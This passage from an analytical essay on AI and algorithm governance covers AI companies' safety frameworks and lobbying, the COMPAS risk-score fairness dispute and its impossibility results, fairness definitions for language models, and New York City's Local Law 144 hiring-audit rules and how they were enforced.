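Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety work to steer regulators towards standards the companies control. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing software in 2003. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, as the makers of that software tried to do with copyright, or it can try to change the law. By the second, Wu meant lobbying, but Yew and Judge think technical work such as AI evaluations can serve the same purpose.

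Yew and Judge argue that companies describe evaluations in two ways. OpenAI's framework refers to "science-backed" tests that reliably show when a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic's to "strong evidence" about what a model can do. If the tests are this good, the public can trust companies to keep their voluntary promises. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies emphasise that the science is young. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in a letter about SB 1047. Companies then fund more research, which makes the tests look more authoritative and gives legislators another reason to wait. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit rating agencies that took money from the banks whose bonds they rated.

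The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because a test can be good enough to help a company make a decision and still be too unsettled to put in a statute. For example, if California had copied Anthropic's sixfold buffer into law in 2023, every large developer would have had to follow a rule that Anthropic itself could not follow.

Yew and Judge also show more clearly what companies said than what effect it had. They deliberately set aside whether the safety techniques work, and they cannot show what legislators would have done without them. Lobbying had mixed results. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software and got a qualified exemption. It also argued that privacy-protecting techniques should take priority over the Act's rules on datasets, but the final Act has no explicit exemption for them.

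SB 53 supports their argument in that it made company-written frameworks the main standard, which is the outcome they warned about. But it also weakens the argument, because the state can now fine a company that breaks its own framework. Breaking a voluntary promise became a legal risk, and a company that only wanted to keep regulators away would have had little reason to support that.

### The bills in Congress

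In October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would leave the government uncertain about what "imminent" meant, whereas SB 1047 would have left companies planning a release uncertain about what "reasonable care" meant. If tests could neither establish nor rule out a danger, the model would usually stay on the market. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

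*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 survey by Transformer, describes three proposals by members of Congress that would give officials more power. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. What counts as "dangerous" would probably depend more on those evaluations than on any phrase in the bills.

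The bills address different problems. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when a model harms outsiders through actions nobody intended, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would require a measure of capability, and Anthropic has already rewritten its own measure of accelerating progress three times.

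## Algorithmic fairness: what happened when "fair" was given formulas

Researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly, gave "fair" exact definitions. In most of the earlier cases, people kept a loose term or dropped it when it became awkward. Fairness researchers had proposed several definitions by the early 2010s, but the definitions became a public issue only in 2016, when journalists and a software company argued over a program that predicts crime.

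### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a story for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters got scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, following a guide from COMPAS's maker, Northpointe. They treated any score above 4 as a flag, because Northpointe labels only scores of 1 to 4 "low". The percentages below cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

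| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the two kinds of error. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had more often given white people a low score.

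Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge. The company pointed out that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either group. It said it had designed the program that way, and that a test that is right equally often for every group cannot be biased. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp accused the reporters of faulty statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and ProPublica defended its work in a *Technical Response to Northpointe*. As a group of researchers wrote in The Washington Post (2016), the two sides disagreed about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. This was the main dispute, and it did not depend on the figures in the table.

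### Four definitions

To state the disagreement exactly, let Y = 1 if a person reoffends and Y = 0 if not. Let S be the person's score, let F = 1 if the tool flags them, and let G be their group, a or b. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Among people who score 7, for example, the same share of each group should reoffend:

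P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Predictive parity applies the same idea to the flag. The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value or PPV, should be equal:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

Equal false positive rates means that people who will not reoffend run the same risk of a flag whichever group they belong to:

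P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

ProPublica also compared false negative rates, the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. A tool has "error rate balance" if its false positive and false negative rates are each equal across groups.

Demographic parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group, whatever the people in it go on to do:

P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

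In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova considers demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring and admissions. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) similarly recommends demographic parity where past records probably reflect prejudice. COMPAS approximately satisfied calibration and predictive parity by race, but not error rate balance or demographic parity.

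### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

Chouldechova showed that the conflict between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who will reoffend. If the tool's false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

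N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ. For example, if a tool finds 60% of reoffenders in each group and 60% of its flags are right in both, its false positive rates will differ whenever the groups reoffend at different rates.

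| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The tool is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

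A designer can decide which equality to give up. If the tool lowered group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, it could find only 26% of group A's reoffenders. In the Broward data, Chouldechova estimated that the same approach would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

The alternative is to let a flag mean different things in different groups, for example by setting a different cutoff for each. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice, but she told ProPublica that producing equal outcomes means "you would have to treat people differently". ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when the COMPAS scores were reinterpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, flags were right 69% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white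 defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They use a stronger form of calibration in which a score is a probability, so that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. A tool can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

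A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

and therefore, unless y = 1,

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless y = 1 and x = 0, meaning every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet the conditions by giving everybody the same score, though that score would not help anyone make a decision. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so it applies to human judges as well as programs.

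How much this matters in practice depends on how close to equal the numbers have to be. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a tool can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. But some people would accept larger gaps, such as the ten-point gap in PPV that Chouldechova's reinterpretation of COMPAS produced when it equalised errors. According to davidhoze, in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that the conflict is weaker than people feared if practitioners tolerate deviations of 2% to 10%.

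### What people gained

Once fairness had formulas, people could state the argument over whether COMPAS was biased as a choice between two definitions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain what each side was defending. Under predictive parity, a high score means the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. Under error rate balance, the two groups have similar error rates. Choosing between them is a value judgment that more data on COMPAS would not settle. There was a proof that these definitions conflict, whereas Jha and colleagues could offer only examples of conflicts between ideals of alignment.

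This fits the disagreement explanation unusually well. Each side rejected the other's definition as the test of fairness, and exact definitions were available as soon as people started arguing, so ignorance had not kept the word loose. Jacobs and Wallach worry that putting the argument into mathematics hid the choice of values from defendants, who had the most to lose from that choice. That is a good reason to explain the formulas in plain language, since a defendant who heard only that the score was "fair" could not have known that anyone had made a choice.

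Outsiders could also audit a program whose workings were secret. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools had found that most had only one or two American studies checking whether they worked, often with the tool's developers as authors. ProPublica published its data, which Chouldechova and Kleinberg's team both used. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants, a question the original story had not focused on.

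Precise definitions deserve only part of the credit for these audits. In 2006 a Salvation Army researcher compared false positives by race for a different tool and found that it wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white people. So the method already existed, and the new elements in 2016 were data on thousands of people and a widely read news story.

People could also show that particular claims were wrong. The identity implies that any program with predictive parity would have produced some gap in error rates in Broward County, so a gap need not come from a defect in the program. Differences in criminal records, which someone defending COMPAS might have cited, did not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still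 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Another possible explanation was that the program had poorer information about Black defendants. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) built their own model from the same records to predict violent crime. It scored a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants, so poorer information probably did not explain the gap.

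But knowing all this did not change what officials did. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores. With precise definitions, people could ask the county which kind of fairness it wanted, but the county did not have to answer.

### What the formulas left out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of a whole legal or social system, and that researchers make a mistake when they treat it as a property of a program. One version of this mistake, which the paper calls the formalism trap, is to assume that mathematics can capture everything people mean by "fair".

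People use "fair" partly to describe how a decision was made. It is illegal to fire someone because of their race but legal to fire the same person for a legitimate reason. The outcome is identical, so a formula that compares outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Even the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that compares the rates at which employers select different groups, only begins a legal inquiry. A court then asks whether the selection test was related to the job and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

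The meaning of "fair" also depends on the setting and changes over time. When a program screens job applications, a wrong rejection ends somebody's chances, while a wrong acceptance means an extra interview for the employer. In a criminal court, the wrong flag may do more damage because it can keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that a guarantee about scores may not hold for decisions, because judges follow the scores only in some cases. They fear "rhetorical closure", in which designers consider the problem solved because their program satisfies a formula.

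Jacobs and Wallach find another gap between what people want to measure and what they do measure. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the program learns that pattern and the audits reproduce it. The base rates of 51% and 39% are also arrest rates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people who appeared not to have reoffended probably had.

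An exact formula that uses a poor proxy can give a false sense of precision. Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example is an American health care program that chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so less money had been spent on them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients the program selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

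Yet Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by also measuring patients' health and comparing it with cost. Jacobs and Wallach recommend a similar approach, in which researchers say what a concept means, list the assumptions behind the measure, and check it against other evidence. Selbst and colleagues would also keep the mathematics, but they want designers to consider the people who use a program and the people it affects before deciding what to measure or whether to build it.

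They show convincingly that the formulas are incomplete, but it is less clear how much the formulas distracted from other questions. Few people outside the field were discussing the error rates of risk scores before 2016, and the argument over formulas led several researchers to ask what an arrest measures.

### Choosing a flattering definition

A company with several definitions to choose from can advertise the one it meets. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention seven common statistics calculated from a table of flags and outcomes. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out that two of them can describe the same harm and differ only in what they divide by. In the worked example, the tool wrongly flags 200 people in group A and 120 in group B. These errors make up 40% of all flags in both groups. Among people who will not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 40% in group A and 17% in group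 B. A vendor could quote the first pair of numbers and a critic the second, and both would be accurate. Hamilton (2019), who studied the language of the COMPAS dispute, treats the choice of error measure as one of the participants' strategies.

A company can also satisfy a definition while defeating its purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black customers. To put numbers on their example, suppose the residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood have an average default risk of 20%, with half at 5% and half at 35%. The bank could tell the two groups apart by income and credit history, but it looks only at the address and gives everyone a score of 20%. If the neighbourhood's Black and white residents default at the same rate, the score is perfectly calibrated. A bank that lends only to people with a risk below 10% can use it to refuse the entire neighbourhood,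 including the half whose risk is 5%. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in which American banks denied loans to minority neighbourhoods.

The redlining example disproves Northpointe's general claim that equal accuracy rules out bias, but it doesn't show that the company chose its definition cynically. Specialists in educational and psychological testing had long accepted calibration as a standard of fairness, and predictive parity is closely related to it. Northpointe's choice was convenient for the company but also conventional, so it is weak evidence for the incentive explanation.

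A company that names its metric also gives critics something to check. Anyone with the underlying data can calculate the other metrics, as researchers did with ProPublica's data. Critics can't do this if the company publishes only the number it likes, much as Google DeepMind reported the less revealing part of a test for social bias. When a company can choose its metric, requiring it to publish the data matters at least as much as defining fairness.

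### When equal numbers leave people worse off

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the more serious objection that enforcing a fairness metric can hurt the people it is meant to protect. They begin with how a court might decide whom to detain. If detaining a person does society c units of harm and preventing a violent crime does it b units of good, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk of committing a violent crime is greater than c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set this threshold at 25%. Applying this threshold to everyone holds all defendants to the same standard.

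The groups would still have different false positive rates, because 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in Broward County were later arrested for a violent offence. To equalise the rates with the least overall harm, a court would have to detain white defendants whose risk was above 17% but Black defendants only if it was above 31%. (The 2018 paper prints these thresholds the other way round, but only this order fits its explanation.) The court would jail some white defendants whom society would prefer to release, and release some Black defendants whom society would prefer to detain. Since most victims of violence know their attackers, much of the harm from these releases would probably fall on Black communities.

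A false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. Suppose police arrest another 667 people from group A for minor drug offences. None of them will reoffend, and the tool flags none of them. The tool has now flagged 200 of the 1,167 people in group A who will not reoffend, so the group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 17%. This matches group B's rate, although the tool is no better. Corbett-Davies and Goel also found that they could equalise the rates in Broward County by making the predictions for Black defendants barely better than guesses.

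Forbidding a program to consider protected characteristics can also do harm. Women who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. A judge who treated the scores alike would be too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

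Other researchers have found similar problems. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) discusses research in which fairness rules push a bank to lend to disadvantaged people who are likely to default. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which has the same title as the 2018 paper, give an example from university admissions where popular definitions of fairness would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen directly for those goals. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that three common rules (ignoring protected characteristics, equalising decisions and equalising errors) often make members of marginalised groups worse off, and can make every group worse off.

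These results depend on the risk estimates being roughly right. If arrests exaggerate the danger that Black defendants pose, a single threshold will detain them at a lower actual risk than white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. They also accept that different thresholds may be reasonable if, for example, detaining a Black defendant does more social damage than detaining a white one.

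Unequal error rates can also matter when they don't prove that a program is faulty. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a flag adds a fixed amount to a person's sentence. In the worked example, if a flag adds 12 months, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and 2.1 in group B. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop a definition based on equal error rates, told ProPublica that one group otherwise ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Corbett-Davies and Goel have a strong case against forcing the rates to be equal, but the rates still show whom the mistakes harm.

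Their objection also depends on exact definitions. They could calculate what would be lost by equalising false positive rates because everyone agreed on what that meant, but nobody could do that calculation for an instruction to "be fair".

### From risk scores to language models

COMPAS makes a few predictions about defendants, and its users can later check them against what happened, whereas a language model might assess a job application, edit an email and recommend a café within the same hour. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that existing definitions of fairness either make no sense for such a model or are impractical to apply. Earlier theorems showed only that certain definitions conflict. The paper makes the stronger claim that developers cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model meets even one demanding definition.

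The rule against using protected characteristics was already difficult to apply to ordinary programs. Married couples with Apple's credit card found that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands, although the bank behind the card said it did not base decisions on gender. The rule is even harder to apply to a language model, because its training text is full of information about people's backgrounds. Models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing such clues would damage the text. In a story about a woman from Portugal who has an easy time in South America, deleting her nationality also removes the hint that she speaks Portuguese and may have gone to Brazil.

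Definitions that compare groups are hard to apply to general-purpose models for a different reason. Calculating a false positive rate requires a particular decision, a population and some way of knowing the right answer, and none of these is fixed for a general-purpose model. Covering ten uses, ten countries and five protected characteristics would already require 500 separate checks. Developers also build products from several models, and Anthis and colleagues note that a system made of fair components is not necessarily fair.

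Researchers often test a model for associations, such as whether it writes more violent words after mentioning Muslims. These tests can reveal a problem, but a good result doesn't show that the model is fair. Anthis and colleagues compare the tests to demographic parity, which people find useful to measure but rarely regard as enough to establish fairness.

Their conclusion is strongest for a developer who wants to call a model "fair" in general. An employer that uses the same model to screen applicants for one job has a specific decision to examine and can calculate selection rates for each group. If the employer later learns which hires do the job well, it can also estimate some error rates, though it won't learn how the rejected applicants would have done. The old definitions therefore still work for many specific uses. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar point about safety, which engineers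 establish for a system in a specific setting.

Anthis and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on such specific tests and on standards for developers' responsibilities. They also suggest using AI to help evaluate models in many more situations than people could cover. But an AI system's judgement is itself a proxy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's approach to language models that grade other models' answers. It examines whether the grades are stable, agree with other measures and capture what they are supposed to. A developer who uses one model to certify the fairness of another must first answer those questions about the grader.

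## New York City's hiring-audit law: a precise metric inside a loose rule

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers that screen applicants with software to have an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates how often applicants from each demographic group get through. The law provides a formula for this calculation but largely lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. The AI safety laws of California and New York State instead define exactly which companies they cover and leave the standard of safety loose.

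### The four-fifths rule

The formula dates from August 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, and three other agencies published the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. If an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

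The rule is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a test gives every applicant the same 50% chance of selection, and ten people from each of two groups apply. The ratio of the groups' selection rates will fall below 0.8 by chance about 56% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen. With large groups, the rule can miss real differences. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large.

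The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.92, but women fail five times as often.

The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A ratio below 0.8 only starts a legal inquiry, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit.

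### What the auditor calculates

Local Law 144 applies the same division to software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

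The employer must post the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race it doesn't know. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

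Some of these ratios are based on too few people to mean much. In DCWP's own example, a tool scored 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If one more had done so, their ratio would have been 1.00. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four women make up 2.4%. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a fairly reliable ratio.

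The formula for scores has a more serious weakness. The first draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, and DCWP later switched to the share above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both versions can miss bias because neither accounts for the whole range of scores. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scorers are all men. The published ratio would be 1.00, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

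The rules also leave some choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't settle, for instance, whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. So the metric was incomplete, but precise enough that two people with the same data and the same reading of the rules would get the same number.

### How the city narrowed the scope

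Before the law passed, people disagreed about which tools it should cover. A November 2020 letter published by BetaNYC (2020), a civic technology group, called the bill's definition "underinclusive" and proposed covering any software meant to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment. The city council chose narrower wording, and DCWP then had to explain what that wording meant.

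| Text | How much the tool must influence the decision |
|---|---|
| Law, 2021 | It must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion |
| First draft rules, September 2022 | It must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule or modify a conclusion reached another way |
| Second draft, December 2022, and final rules, April 2023 | The same, without "or modify" |

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and experience and a written test 30% each, the law covers the software. If the employer gives all three equal weight, the law no longer covers it, even though the score's weight has fallen only from 40% to about 33%. Most recruiters probably don't use exact weights, so whether the law applies may depend on how the employer describes their habits.

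DCWP said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a civil rights group, replied that the change created a loophole that "could swallow the law", because employers could call a tool's output a recommendation and have a person approve it. At a January hearing held by DCWP (2023), Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI called the bar "excessively high" and said it was extremely rare for employers to use tools as the definition described. Auditors would gain customers from a broader law, but civil rights groups without that incentive agreed with Brown.

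Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the second draft and interviewed people in the new auditing business. Software vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law was too broad, while civil society groups thought it was too narrow. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition, but industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. This is good evidence of what industry wanted, but the comments cannot show who asked DCWP to remove "or modify", because they came after it had done so.

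Some of DCWP's decisions went against industry. ADP, a large payroll and hiring-software company, asked DCWP to let companies use their own staff as auditors, and DCWP refused. The hospital system NYU Langone, in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), objected to the ten-day notice period because it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year. DCWP kept the notice period, and in the final rules it also widened the definition of machine learning after critics complained that the drafts would exempt simple algorithms.

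In *New York City Proposes Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Ray and Paretti (2022), lawyers at a firm that represents employers, welcomed the first draft for providing "much-needed clarity". The critics, perhaps surprisingly, wanted looser language. Brown asked DCWP to delete its explanation of "substantially assist", and the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested leaving the phrase with its ordinary meaning. An employer unsure whether a tool "substantially assists" its recruiters might commission an audit to be safe, but one that has read the three conditions can arrange its hiring so that none applies.

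### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

The largest early check on compliance was *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

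| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers without a posted audit may or may not have broken the law. An employer might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It might have posted an audit where the students didn't look, or have one it has chosen to hide. It might also be waiting for an auditor or be unaware of the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score. The study's title is its name for this situation, in which nobody can establish whether a missing audit is a violation.

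Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, even though more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

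A rejected applicant could use a bad audit result in a discrimination lawsuit, so employers have a reason not to publish one. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

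### What the published numbers hide

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Low ratios could still be rare, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and one low figure is enough to put it in the 53%. The finding also shows that some employers publish unflattering results.

Missing information was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

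s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x)

For the lower figure, the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them. For the upper figure, they assumed that it selected them. For example, if the tool selected 50 of 100 known applicants and 50 others are unknown, the rate could be as low as 33% or as high as 67%. If the best-performing group has a rate of 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

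Employers without enough data of their own may also use "test data", which DCWP defines only as data that did not come from real use of the tool. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores usually give every group about the same result, whatever the tool does to real applicants. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool worked at any one employer. 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rules require.

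Employers and auditors had some discretion in applying the formula. But a critic can find a ratio above 1 by reading the audit, and can check a suspicious figure against the applicant numbers beside it. An employer that decides it is exempt publishes nothing that anyone could check.

### Whether a clear formula made the scope matter more

The argument over scope began before the city settled on a metric, since BetaNYC's letter came almost two years before the first draft rules. But the formula probably made the scope more important. An employer that accepts that it is covered has to publish specific numbers, while one that gives a score slightly less weight can decide for itself that it is exempt and publish none. If the law had required only a statement that the employer hires fairly, few employers would have needed an exemption.

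*Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check that by looking at the software, and writing the definition took no new science, so ignorance does not explain the law's narrow scope. The drawback of a wider definition is that it would also require audits of tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. But the objections largely followed people's interests and aims, as both the incentive and disagreement explanations predict, and the companies that a wider definition would have burdened got most of what they wanted.

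The scope is still unsettled. A bill in the New York State Senate would cover only tools designed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision, which it defines as counting for more than all other factors combined. It would exempt the score with 40% of the weight, which the city's rule covers.

Anthropic's policy on outside reviews of its Risk Reports has a similar weakness, because the company decides which of its models are capable enough to require a review.

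The law has still done some good. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. A precise calculation can also force a company to face a problem, if the company agrees to do it. An auditor described clients going through something like the stages of grief when they saw their results, first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data.

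### Enforcement in the city and in Washington

The city did little to test employers' claims that they were exempt. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the department.

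DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These failures had little to do with the definition, since both teams applied the same law to the same companies.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to fix complaint handling, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge how much the recruiter relies on its score. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on compliance, expects stricter enforcement and higher fines.

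In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices for harming a group and don't require proof of intent. The order did not repeal the four-fifths rule, and the Labor Department's copy of the guidelines was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits, because a president cannot repeal a civil rights statute by executive order.

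The federal retreat affects Local Law 144 because the city relied on others to act on the numbers. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 now has less to fear from federal investigators, which might encourage more openness but also gives the employer less reason to replace the tool.

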